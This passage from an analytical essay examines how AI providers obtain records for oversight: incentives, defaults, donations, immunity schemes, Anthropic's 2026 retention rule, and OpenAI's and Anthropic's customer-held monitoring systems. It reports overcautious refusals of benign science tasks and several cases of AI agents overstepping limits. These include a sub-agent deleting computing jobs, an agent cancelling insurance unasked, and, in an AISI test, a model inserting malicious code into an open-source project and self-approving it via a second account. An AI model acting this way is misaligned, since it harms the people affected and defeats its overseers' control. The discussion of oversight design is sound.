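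The terms don't give the number of participants, but OpenAI presumably wouldn't have kept a two-month offer going for so long if few businesses had accepted it. But the programme is a poor way to get data for oversight. OpenAI already keeps ordinary API customers' traffic in its abuse-monitoring log, whether or not they take the free tokens, and the programme excludes ZDR customers, whose traffic OpenAI doesn't keep. The free allowance doesn't cover tool use, so it gives businesses that run agents little reason to share. OpenAI also tells participants not to share anything sensitive or confidential. That is sensible for training data, but an overseer often has to read sensitive material to tell whether an agent did its job.

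A provider could fix some of this by offering credits for records of agents' tool use, and by extending the offer to ZDR customers who are willing to share part of their traffic. But the free tokens would still go to the business that built an app, while much of the text comes from the app's users. The MIT experiment raises the same problem. OpenAI makes the business confirm that it has the necessary permissions, so the business that gets the reward is also responsible for asking users.

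### Defaults

A default setting can get people to share data without offering them anything in return. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train its models on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users saw a window with a large "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller training switch that was already on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without touching the switch agreed to training and to having their data kept for five years instead of 30 days.

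The gift-card experiment suggests that such a switch could matter a lot, since most shoppers kept whichever card they started with. AI users would also have trouble correcting a default they dislike, because many don't know what the default is. About 60% of Zou's participants didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations.

The extra years of data from coding agents could be very valuable to an overseer, even though the bargain is mainly about training. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* points out that a coding transcript contains the agent's tests and the user's complaints when something doesn't work. Companies want these because they show a model what success looks like, but the complaints can also reveal that an agent claimed to have finished a job when it hadn't. The post also speculates that companies may sell coding subscriptions cheaply partly to get this data. If so,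 the discount gives users little incentive to share, because those who opt out pay the same price.

An advantage of sharing by default over rewarding people for sharing is that the records will be more representative than those of volunteers, because they will include many users who have no strong feelings either way. Some selection bias will remain, because the people with the most sensitive correspondence may be the ones who opt out. The overseer also gets this better sample by including people who didn't notice they had a choice, so it can't honestly say they all agreed.

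A third option is for the provider to make people choose, with neither answer selected in advance. In the gift-card experiment, the choices of shoppers who chose freely fell between those of the two groups who started with a card. Their choices may have depended on which card they read about first, so a provider that wanted a fair result could randomize the order. It would get fewer records than if sharing were the default, but it would have better reason to think the people in them were willing to share.

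### Donations and useful warnings

Some people might share their records because they want to help. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the American civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, proposed that AI companies let users donate their chat histories to researchers. A company could add a "Share your data with researchers" option, or make it easy for users to download their histories and pass them on. Researchers could also collect donations without the company's help, through a browser extension. Nicholas wanted lawmakers to protect researchers who did this with users' consent.

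Nicholas proposed donation because policymakers had no independent data on how people used chatbots, so they couldn't tell which of the many possible harms were common. Donation would give researchers evidence that the company hadn't selected. He notes that a request for an email demanding repayment of a debt might come from a fraudster or from someone too embarrassed to chase a colleague for money, and researchers can't tell which from the chat alone. A researcher in touch with the donor could ask, which is an advantage of donation that Nicholas doesn't discuss.

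Nicholas thinks donation raises few privacy concerns, since users choose whether to donate. He accepts that the sample may be biased, because donors need the interest and technical skill to take part. His view of privacy is reasonable for chatbot conversations, which are the subject of his report, but much less convincing for an agent's records, where a donor may be giving away other people's letters.

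The main chatbots have not made a donation button standard. OpenAI and Anthropic have published statistics about what people use their systems for, which is closer to another of Nicholas's proposals, that companies issue transparency reports. ChatGPT users can download their histories, so a researcher can collect donations one person at a time. But when Sheahan and Carroll needed public chat data in 2026, they still used WildChat's old conversations.

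Providers can also offer users a useful service that depends on monitoring, such as a warning when an API key appears to have been stolen. A business whose key is stolen may have to pay for the thief's use and explain the damage to its own customers. The provider could often give this warning using only records of volumes, times, locations and types of task, without the text. The offer should attract honest businesses with a lot to lose.

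A personal agent's provider could do something similar for model failures. It might send Ruth a weekly list of actions that her agent took without asking, including "cancelled a home insurance policy as a duplicate", and invite her to mark any that were wrong. She would get a chance to reinstate her mother's insurance before the pipe burst, and the provider would get a confirmed failure to study. In the earlier model, this replaces the payment with a larger benefit to Ruth herself.

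It is hard to predict how many people would share more for this kind of help. Tran and colleagues' participants rated their willingness to give a chatbot their email at only 17 out of 100 in exchange for more personalised answers. But a warning that someone is using your account is a more definite benefit than personalisation, and people may value it more after a theft than before one.

### Whether people know what they are sharing

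All of these bargains assume that people know something about what they are giving away. Zou thinks ignorance is the main obstacle. More than 80% of participants were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but concern was only weakly related to whether they acted on it. Participants who knew their assistant's training policy used, on average, 0.34 more of five protective tools, such as temporary chats, than those who didn't. Each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with using only 0.17 more tools.

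This doesn't prove that informing people would change what they do, because people who already want to protect themselves are more likely to look up the policy. In an experiment where students chose a Bitcoin wallet, Athey and colleagues found that telling them more about the privacy trade-offs didn't stop them from acting against their stated preferences. That result is stronger evidence, although choosing a Bitcoin wallet is not much like deciding who may read your chats.

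People can also miss a disclosure in text they are reading. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, gave 300 people a writing task, such as replying to a friend who wanted help with a job application. Each participant wrote a draft and then compared it with one by an AI agent that had access to the same invented background material. The agent's draft always revealed something sensitive. In the job scenario, it told the friend about another candidate's traumatic experience. The researchers didn't mention privacy until participants had chosen a draft, and then asked how harmful each disclosure would be.

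Participants' own drafts revealed, on average, 15.7% of the items they later rated as harmful. The drafts they chose revealed 55.0% if people who thought both drafts were good are counted as accepting the agent's, and 38.4% if only those who preferred the agent's draft are counted. Only 28.3% of participants rejected the agent's draft and gave privacy as a reason. Many of the others judged the drafts by tone or wording.

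Most participants didn't notice the leaks, which is what the experiment was designed to test. It doesn't show how often agents leak, because the researchers picked drafts that leaked and used models that are now old. The participants were also handling fictional secrets and might have been more careful with their own.

Many users who approve each message an agent sends will also approve the leaks, which is an argument for having someone else check what agents do. It is also a reason to doubt users' consent to that checking, because someone who overlooks a harmful sentence in a short email is unlikely to know what is in three months of an agent's logs.

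The researchers next listed the sensitive items separately, and said whom each one concerned and who would receive it. The share of participants who raised privacy concerns about the agent then rose from 15% to 37%. One remedy would be for software to list sensitive items this way. Before Ruth shared the insurance episode, it could tell her that the episode included her mother's hospital stay and her sister's marriage, and offer to remove them, so that she would at least know what she was agreeing to.

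Asking users about every item would soon become tiresome, so software could predict their answers instead. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which data they would let a personal assistant share in various situations. People often allowed too much or too little, but their choices were fairly consistent and resembled those of other participants, so the researchers could train a model to predict them. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% for high-confidence predictions.

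An agent that made twenty such decisions a day with 85.1% accuracy would get about three wrong. A model trained on people's choices may also learn their mistakes, including their habit of allowing too much. Even a correct guess about Ruth's answer is not the same as asking her, at least to someone who thinks of privacy as control. Prediction seems better suited to deciding which requests are unusual enough to ask her about.

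### What people hide

Sometimes people know exactly what a record contains and don't want anyone to see it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, surveyed 180 users of chatbots and similar systems, and 62% said they had kept some of their use secret. Over a third of the 125 cases they described involved sensitive topics such as sex, health or personal advice. In others, people who had used a chatbot for work, essays or messages to a partner were afraid of seeming incompetent or insincere, and some felt they had cheated.

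The researchers then asked 300 people to imagine using a chatbot for a task and say whether they would hide this even if someone asked about it. For a general information search, 16% said they would, compared with 54% for tasks such as schoolwork, creative writing and messages to other people. Age, personality and general concern about privacy made no significant difference. The type of task mattered mainly because it changed how harshly people expected others to judge them.

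These people were hiding their use from bosses, teachers and partners, and may not have minded what the AI company saw. The results are therefore most worrying for employers that oversee their staff's use of AI. An employee who fears looking incompetent can use a personal account, and her employer will see only the tasks she is comfortable showing. Something similar could happen in any voluntary scheme. Selection bias usually arises because people who opt in differ from those who don't, but people who opt in may also leave out their most embarrassing tasks.

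Free credits probably wouldn't persuade her to include them. If she is afraid of being judged or punished, the overseer has to address that fear directly, as aviation has done for fifty years.

### Protection from punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

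The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had aviation expertise but no power to punish anyone, took over collecting the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others.

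A pilot who has broken a rule sends NASA an account of what happened. NASA removes the names and other identifying details, and returns a dated slip to the pilot as proof of having reported. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence as long as

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified;
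- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

FAA rules also forbid the agency to use the reports themselves as evidence for punishing people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports since 1976 and now gets around 100,000 a year. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The volume shows that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers if doing so is safer than keeping quiet, though it doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented.

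An AI version could take reports from employees who used an agent against company policy, or from businesses whose agents had harmed a customer. A provider might promise not to suspend an account over an honest mistake that its owner reported promptly, and a regulator might waive a fine. The recipient should probably be an independent body, for the same reason that pilots preferred NASA. Reporters would describe the incident in their own words and attach only the relevant part of the log, so they would reveal much less than under continuous monitoring. The body could remove the names of bystanders as well as users.

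The aviation bargain works partly because pilots can lose their licences. Ruth faces no penalty for her agent's mistake, so she would need a reason other than immunity to report it. Immunity could be worth a lot to the businesses that build and deploy agents, because they may face lawsuits and fines. They would still need an assurance that a report couldn't be used against them in court, which neither a provider nor a regulator can give alone.

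Immunity also does little to help detect misuse. The aviation system excludes deliberate violations, and an AI version would have to do the same, or people could do harm and then escape punishment by reporting it. An overseer couldn't use the reports to calculate how often agents fail, because the number of reports depends on who chooses to write in. People can also report only what they have noticed, so without a list of her agent's actions, Ruth would have had nothing to report until the flat flooded.

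## Making data retention a condition of using the strongest models

A provider that wants to see users' records doesn't have to pay for them. It can refuse to supply its best model to anyone who won't share. Under this kind of conditional access, a user in the model of Ruth's choice shares when

own benefit + extra value of the strongest model ≥ privacy cost

The extra value is how much more the model is worth to the user than the best alternative that doesn't require sharing. Ruth's benefit is 1 and her privacy loss is 10, so the extra value would have to be at least 9 for her to share. The provider pays no cash, but the extra value shrinks whenever a rival releases a similar model with better privacy terms.

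Conditional access is much better for detecting misuse than credits and donations, because nobody can use the model without being observed. Someone planning harm has to accept that or settle for another model. But the condition works badly with organisations that owe confidentiality to others, such as law firms, which can't hand over clients' secrets however good the model is.

The main test of conditional access so far began in June 2026, when Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its strongest models.

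### The June rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 went to approved partners only, and Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, went on general sale. Anthropic announced in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that it would keep all prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days on every platform that offered them, and that it would do the same for later models with similar capabilities.

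Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept chats on its consumer plans and ordinary business traffic for up to 30 days. The rule affected organisations with ZDR, which Anthropic had granted only to business customers it approved case by case. They could keep ZDR on older models, but had to turn on retention to use Fable 5. On Anthropic's own platform they could turn on retention for one workspace at a time, so a bank could use Fable 5 to write software and an older model with ZDR for work on customers' accounts.

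Anthropic required data retention mainly because some attacks show up only across many requests. It also wanted the data to help it find and reduce false positives, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. False positives were a problem for honest users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of long-running agents. The model treated science questions as cybersecurity or biology risks and passed them to an older model. But Anthropic could have looked for such mistakes in the traffic of customers who had never had zero data retention (ZDR).

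Anthropic promised not to train models on the retained data. Under the June terms, its employees could read a conversation only if software had flagged it for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would read these conversations with tools that prevented copying and downloading, and a tamper-proof log would record each time they opened one. The company would delete everything after 30 days, except material that was part of a safety investigation or that the law required it to keep.

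By July, Anthropic had loosened the published terms. A flag for "potential harm" was now enough to allow human review, and the terms gave it as only one example of what could. Anthropic could now keep data past the 30 days because of an automated flag, without an investigation, and the description of the reviewers' tools no longer mentioned copying or downloading. Anthropic may not have changed what its reviewers do, but false flags matter more under the new wording. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of a law firm's million requests, Anthropic could keep 1,000 innocent requests for up to two years under its general policy.

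### How customers responded

Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention rule, Babu reported for Reuters on 10 June, citing unnamed sources in The Verge. The company was worried about customer data and confidential information. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reports that it also feared Anthropic's investigators might open flagged data, which would expose that data to a rival.

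The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* pointed out that Microsoft was meanwhile selling the same model to other businesses. Those businesses could decide for themselves whether to use it, which makes this less hypocritical than it sounds. In its Copilot office software, Microsoft leaves Fable 5 off until a customer's administrator opts in, and warns that the model's provider, not Microsoft, will control the stored data. The administrator makes that choice on behalf of every employee and everyone who writes to them.

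Anthropic's data retention rule was meant to improve its oversight of users, but it also made it harder for outsiders to check its model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of abstract reasoning tests, refused to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5. ARC Prize keeps some of its questions private and requires a zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreement from every provider it tests, because a model that has already seen the questions could score well without reasoning. The foundation offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Its tests measure ability, not safety, but any outside tester with secret questions would face the same problem.

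*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses also declined to use Fable 5, but gives no figure. Early figures would be hard to interpret anyway. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, and the company complied by disabling them for everyone (JetStream Security, *AI Advisory*, 2026). Customers therefore had three days to try Fable 5 before losing access until 1 July, and some may have stayed away afterwards for fear of another shutdown.

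Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* reproduces endorsements of the rule from security chiefs at Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Anthropic chose which statements to publish, so the endorsements don't show what most customers thought. Stripe also praised the later system that let it keep its logs in its own cloud account.

### What Anthropic told its critics in August

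In its risk report of 14 August, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It still considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span many requests.

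The risk report contains better evidence for retention than the June announcement did. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, highlights attacks that use a stolen account or key against the customer that owns it. Anthropic said it had seen such attacks and had caught several only by looking across many requests. Checking requests one at a time had therefore missed real attacks on the customers whom the retention rule annoyed, though "several" doesn't give a detection rate.

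Another incident shows how stored records help when a safeguard fails. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological risks were not running on traffic from the outside workers who rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The same fault stopped the system from recording which messages the filters would have flagged, but Anthropic had kept transcripts and later ran a newer classifier over them. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. Under ZDR, Anthropic could not have checked. But a thirty-day log would have held only the last of the eleven months, so the incident also supports keeping records much longer than Anthropic asked its customers to accept.

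Records also help people investigate model failures. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task, and one of its sub-agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

### The retreat from the rule

On 19 August, five days after the risk report, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. Without naming Anthropic, it said that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' duties to the people they serve. OpenAI proposed instead to use a system called Private Safety Processing, which would look for misuse across interactions and send OpenAI only a safety signal. It began introducing the system on 22 September,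 according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

On 20 August, the day after OpenAI's post, Reuters reported that Anthropic would let businesses keep the required 30 days of data on their own cloud infrastructure. Anthropic confirmed the plan on 1 September and named the system Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 with ZDR. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the system entered public beta in late November. It was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and was due to reach Microsoft's later.

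In December 2026 the terms for Fable 5.2, the newest model on general sale, depend on who the customer is.

| Customer | What happens to prompts and outputs |
|---|---|
| Individual on a consumer plan | Anthropic keeps them under its usual consumer terms |
| Business on standard terms | Anthropic or its cloud partner keeps them for at least 30 days |
| Eligible business with temporary ZDR | Nobody keeps them for monitoring; software checks each request as it arrives |
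| Eligible business using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The business can keep them in its own cloud account, where software looks for patterns |

The temporary ZDR covers a business's internal applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Some companies that build products on Claude may also extend it to their business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. Extending it this way deserves some caution, because a ZDR service hid the scientists' prompts in the biology case that Anthropic investigated in May.

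### Privacy as a way to compete

Anthropic's fear that competitors would not follow can be modeled as a two-player game. Two providers, A and B, each decide whether to require retention or offer ZDR. Customers who care about privacy are worth 10 in total. The providers split them equally if they offer the same terms, but if only one offers ZDR, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each provider that requires retention also prevents some serious misuse, which is worth 2 to each company, since a disaster involving either company's model would bring distrust and regulation on both.

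| Payoffs (A, B) | B requires retention | B offers ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| A requires retention | 9, 9 | 4, 10 |
| A offers ZDR | 10, 4 | 5, 5 |

A is better off offering ZDR whatever B does. If B requires retention, A gets 10 by offering ZDR and 9 by requiring retention. If B offers ZDR, A gets 5 by offering it too and 4 by requiring retention. The same is true of B, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both offer ZDR and get 5, although each would get 9 if both required retention.

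The dilemma arises because a provider that requires retention alone loses 3 from departing customers and gains only 2 in safety. If it lost only 1, requiring retention would be the better choice whatever its rival did. That could explain why Anthropic acted alone in June. It may have expected Fable 5 to be so much better than the alternatives that few customers would leave, or it may have valued preventing misuse more than its rivals did. Such a rule is hard to sustain because any lead over competitors tends to be temporary.

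The payoffs count only what matters to the two companies. Customers may be glad that neither company keeps their data, and a law that solved the companies' dilemma would do so by requiring both to keep it. Whether 9 each is better for society than 5 each depends on how much misuse retention prevents, and neither company has published a measurement of that.

The companies also found a third option, monitoring records that the customer holds. Suppose this costs a provider 1 to build, attracts as many customers as ZDR, and prevents three-quarters as much misuse as retention, a benefit worth 1.5 to each company. A provider that chooses it gets 0.5 more than with plain ZDR, whatever its rival does. If both choose it, each gets 7, which is less than the 9 from joint retention, but neither has a reason to go back to ZDR or to require customers to let it retain their data.

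Events fit this version of the game fairly well. OpenAI could have won over Anthropic's unhappy customers just by promising ZDR, but it also announced a way to monitor across requests. Anthropic gave up holding the data but kept the monitoring. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said that in August Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

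Competition was only one cause of Anthropic's change. Reuters' source said that Anthropic had been working on it for months with more than 100 customers, so the work began well before OpenAI's post. But those customers' complaints had more influence because they could switch to a competitor.

### Less oversight or better design

Anthropic can now see less than it could under the June rule. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, warnings go to the customer's security team, and no Anthropic employee reads the conversations. This should work well for stolen keys and for agents that exceed their instructions, because the customer is the victim and knows its own business best. It works much less well if the customer is doing the harm. For example, the Moscow design bureau that used Claude to buy restricted technology would not have reported itself. A large bank is an unlikely front for such an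 operation, so little oversight is lost as long as Anthropic chooses eligible customers carefully.

Compared with ordinary ZDR, though, the new systems add oversight, because the older safeguards judged each request alone. They may also add oversight compared with the June rule, because customers that refused Fable 5 gave Anthropic no records from it. If monitoring in the customer's cloud catches three-quarters as much misuse as retention does, retention catches more overall only if more than three-quarters of these customers accept it. Refusing also leaves customers without the strongest model, which prevents some misuse, but they may buy a similar model from a competitor.

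Oversight was weakest in the autumn, when for about twelve weeks between the September announcement and the public beta, eligible customers could use Fable models with neither retention nor monitoring across requests. In August, Anthropic had described retention as essential to catching attacks of this kind. It could reasonably argue that these customers were known companies with their own security teams, but big companies also attract credential thieves, and credential theft was one of Anthropic's best arguments for requiring retention.

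The dispute seems to have produced better design after a temporary loss of oversight, but only if the new systems catch a good share of what retention would have caught. Competition doesn't guarantee this, because customers can see where their data is stored but can't easily see how many attacks a monitor misses. In the game, a provider whose monitoring was worth only 0.8 to it would do better to offer plain ZDR and save the cost of 1, and it might do better still to run a cheap system and advertise it as a safeguard.

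### Who could bargain

Anthropic designed a system to address businesses' objections. It says it consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These companies explained that when they add another company to those that hold their data, they have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Many also work under rules about who may read privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety, so their own staff have to check any warnings. Anthropic agreed to let them keep the data and encryption keys and do the reviews themselves. "We helped shape these safeguards because our industry needs them," the security chief of Wells Fargo said, in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Customers who choose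 their own storage pay the cloud provider for it, but Anthropic charges nothing extra.

Individuals couldn't negotiate in this way. When Anthropic asked consumers in 2025 to decide whether to allow training on their data and five-year retention, it exempted businesses. Some Reddit users said the change was making them reconsider the company, according to EMARKETER's *AI's appetite for data tests Anthropic's user trust*, but Anthropic kept the five-year period. Neither company's new system covers consumer plans. Ruth could leave Anthropic in protest, but OpenAI doesn't offer zero data retention on its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans either.

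The same game explains the difference. If consumers don't change providers over retention, each company's payoff is 2 higher when it keeps the data, whatever its rival does. Individuals may care more than their behaviour suggests, since Zou's participants were willing to pay to avoid human review. But most of them didn't know their assistant's training policy, and people who don't know the terms can't choose a provider by them. A bank has lawyers who read the terms, and losing its business would cost a provider far more than losing one person's subscription.

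Providers have good reasons to treat consumers somewhat differently. A provider knows who a bank is and has a contract with it, whereas almost anyone can open a personal account. Ruth also lacks a bank's security team to receive warnings. But her information may be just as sensitive. If the hospital treating Ruth's mother uses Claude through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it can keep the mother's records from Anthropic, while Anthropic's ordinary consumer terms would cover Ruth's emails about the same illness. An independent body that held the keys and received the warnings for many individuals could give them some of what the banks obtained, though somebody would have to pay for it.

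### Verified identity in exchange for stronger capabilities

Providers can also offer fewer restrictions to users who prove who they are and what they do. As of December 2026, Anthropic supplies the Mythos models only to approved partners. At the June launch, these were members of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. SecurityBrief Asia reported that a small number of biology researchers would follow, with a version that lacked the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept those against cyberattacks. Partners therefore get only the extra capability their work requires. They must also accept data retention, because the temporary ZDR option covers the Fable models but not the Mythos models.

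An identity check can be very informative in fields where honest and dangerous requests look alike. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people asking for advanced help with toxins means harm. Nine-tenths of the honest ones can prove that they work at a recognised laboratory, but only 2% of the others can. Among those who pass, the proportion who mean harm is

(0.001 × 0.02) / (0.001 × 0.02 + 0.999 × 0.9) ≈ 1 in 45,000

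The check reduces the risk by a factor of about 45 without anyone reading a conversation. It disadvantages the tenth of honest researchers who fail it, perhaps because they work alone or at an institution the provider doesn't recognise. It also reduces researchers' privacy, since the provider can now connect a researcher's name to every question it keeps a record of.

Vetting a customer doesn't reveal who is using the customer's key. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. According to rud.is, they could access that model for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The risk report also warns that closing every other route to an unrestricted model makes stealing the model itself more attractive.

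Verifying customers doesn't prevent model failures either. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, is among the easiest customers to verify. In July 2026 it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models with internet access, including Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. In ten of the runs, the models took unauthorised action against real targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, using a second account to approve its own change. The institute had not asked for any of these actions, so someone had to review what the models did to discover them.

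## Monitoring designed to reveal less

Payments and conditions of access are meant to persuade users to accept a loss of privacy. An overseer can also try to reduce the loss. In the model of Ruth's choice, a developer had to pay her 9 to share her records. If a better design cut her privacy loss from 10 to 2, a payment of 1 would be enough. The design might also protect her sister, which paying Ruth does not do.

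### One answer and nothing else

An airport officer who opens a suitcase to look for explosives also sees the medicines and letters inside. A sniffer dog can check for explosives without revealing those other contents. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) argues that many conflicts over privacy come from this kind of bundling, in which nobody can learn one fact without getting a record that contains many others. The paper proposes *structured transparency*, which lets particular people learn particular facts for an agreed purpose and reveals as little else as possible.

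The paper divides the task into five parts. Suppose the question is whether Ruth's agent was right to cancel the second insurance policy.

- *Input privacy* means that a program can read her emails and the policies without its operator seeing them.
- *Output privacy* means that nobody can work back from the answer to other facts in her inbox.
- *Input verification* means that the overseer can tell whether the records are genuine.
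- *Output verification* means that the overseer can tell whether the agreed program produced the answer.
- *Flow governance* settles who may change the question, and whose agreement they need.

With all five in place, a program could read the whole thread and report only that the agent had cancelled a policy that wasn't a duplicate. The developer would learn about the mistake but not about the hospital or the marriage. But the developer's engineers would want to know why the agent had confused the two policies. Perhaps both came from the same insurer, or the flat's address appeared only in an attachment. Each answer would reveal a little more about the family. Structured transparency therefore works best for questions an overseer can write down in advance, and less well for finding failures that nobody has thought of.

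### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for business customers with zero data retention (ZDR), which otherwise lets software check each request only as it arrives. Gogia, the Greyhound Research analyst, points out in CBINEWS that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something over time. OpenAI's solution is to have the customer keep the memory. As OpenAI described it in August, the system works like this:

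1. The customer's software sends a request, and OpenAI's existing safety software checks it individually.
2. The content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that keeps the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.
3. Automated systems examine related interactions together, looking for patterns such as repeated attempts to get round a safeguard.
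4. If they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives a safety signal that contains only the category of activity and its severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records and, if it wants to appeal, can choose to show OpenAI the relevant content.

The encryption keeps OpenAI's staff and anyone who steals the stored files from reading the content, but the monitoring software has to decrypt the text to read it. "Zero retention" describes only what OpenAI keeps, and the customer now has to store records it might otherwise have deleted.

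A signal can reveal a good deal even without any text, and short signals protect people in large organisations much better than people with personal accounts. OpenAI learns little about any one person at a drug company with 10,000 employees from the signal "biology, high severity". If OpenAI extended the system to personal accounts, "self-harm, high severity" beside Ruth's name might be the most private fact in her record.

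OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, the month the rollout began. Its documentation now refers customers to the paper for details of one of the exceptions to ZDR.

### When OpenAI may keep content anyway

OpenAI has promised to keep offering ZDR for its strongest models as a general policy. But according to its developer documentation, it can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer if it notifies that customer in writing beforehand. The customer then moves to one of two other arrangements.

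| Arrangement | Where OpenAI's documentation puts the content | When OpenAI's staff may read text |
|---|---|---|
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | In storage that the customer controls | If the customer shares it |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | In encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | If the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | After a classifier flags it |

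The documentation states no condition for moving a customer to Private Retention. OpenAI can move a customer to Safety Retention only if doing so is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". Staff may then read anything that a classifier marks as a possible breach of OpenAI's usage policies or the customer's contract, even if the breach would be much less serious than the activity that justified the move.

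Some exception of this kind is hard to avoid. If OpenAI could never investigate a worrying signal, it would have to either cut off a customer that might be innocent or ignore one that might be dangerous. Reading the flagged content for a limited time is often the milder option. A customer with strict confidentiality duties still needs to know about the exception before it signs, because it may have promised its own clients that no outsider will read their documents.

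OpenAI's exception for images of possible child sexual abuse applies under Private Retention too, and a person reviews each image that the software flags.

Coverage also depends on how a business connects to the model. OpenAI's API has separate addresses, called endpoints, for different services. The main endpoints for generating text are eligible for ZDR, but the one for agents is not eligible for ZDR, Private Retention or Safety Retention. For that endpoint, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and the agent's working data until the customer deletes it. A business can avoid this by running the agent on its own computers and using OpenAI only to generate text. If the agent then sends data to another company's tool, that company's retention policy applies.

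### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Help Net Security reports that the banks that helped Anthropic design its system wanted to settle who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what software could see, and when, if ever, a person could look at the data. Anthropic responded with three features that a customer can turn on separately. The first keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the second encrypts it with the customer's keys, and the third makes the review fully automated. Anthropic's software then analyses a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked a customer's credentials. Flags go to the customer, whose staff decide whether they are right and what to do.

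Because the features are separate, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can work differently at different companies. If a customer moved the logs to its own account but left automated review off, Anthropic's staff would presumably still review some of what the software flagged. Anyone who wants to know how a hospital protects its patients' records would need to ask which features it had turned on.

The cloud provider charges the customer for storage and for *egress*, the transfer of data out of the account. The second charge suggests that Anthropic's software copies content out of the account to analyse it, at least temporarily. If so, the customer controls the lasting copy, but Anthropic's computers still handle the text each time the monitor reads it.

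The first customers had the system by 24 November, according to Europa Press's *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). It is still in public beta in early December.

### Where the two designs differ

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who can hold the content | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer, if it turns this on |
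| Who operates the detector | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who receives the full alert | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider receives | The category and severity | Not specified in Anthropic's announcement |
| State in December 2026 | Rolling out since 22 September | Public beta since late November |

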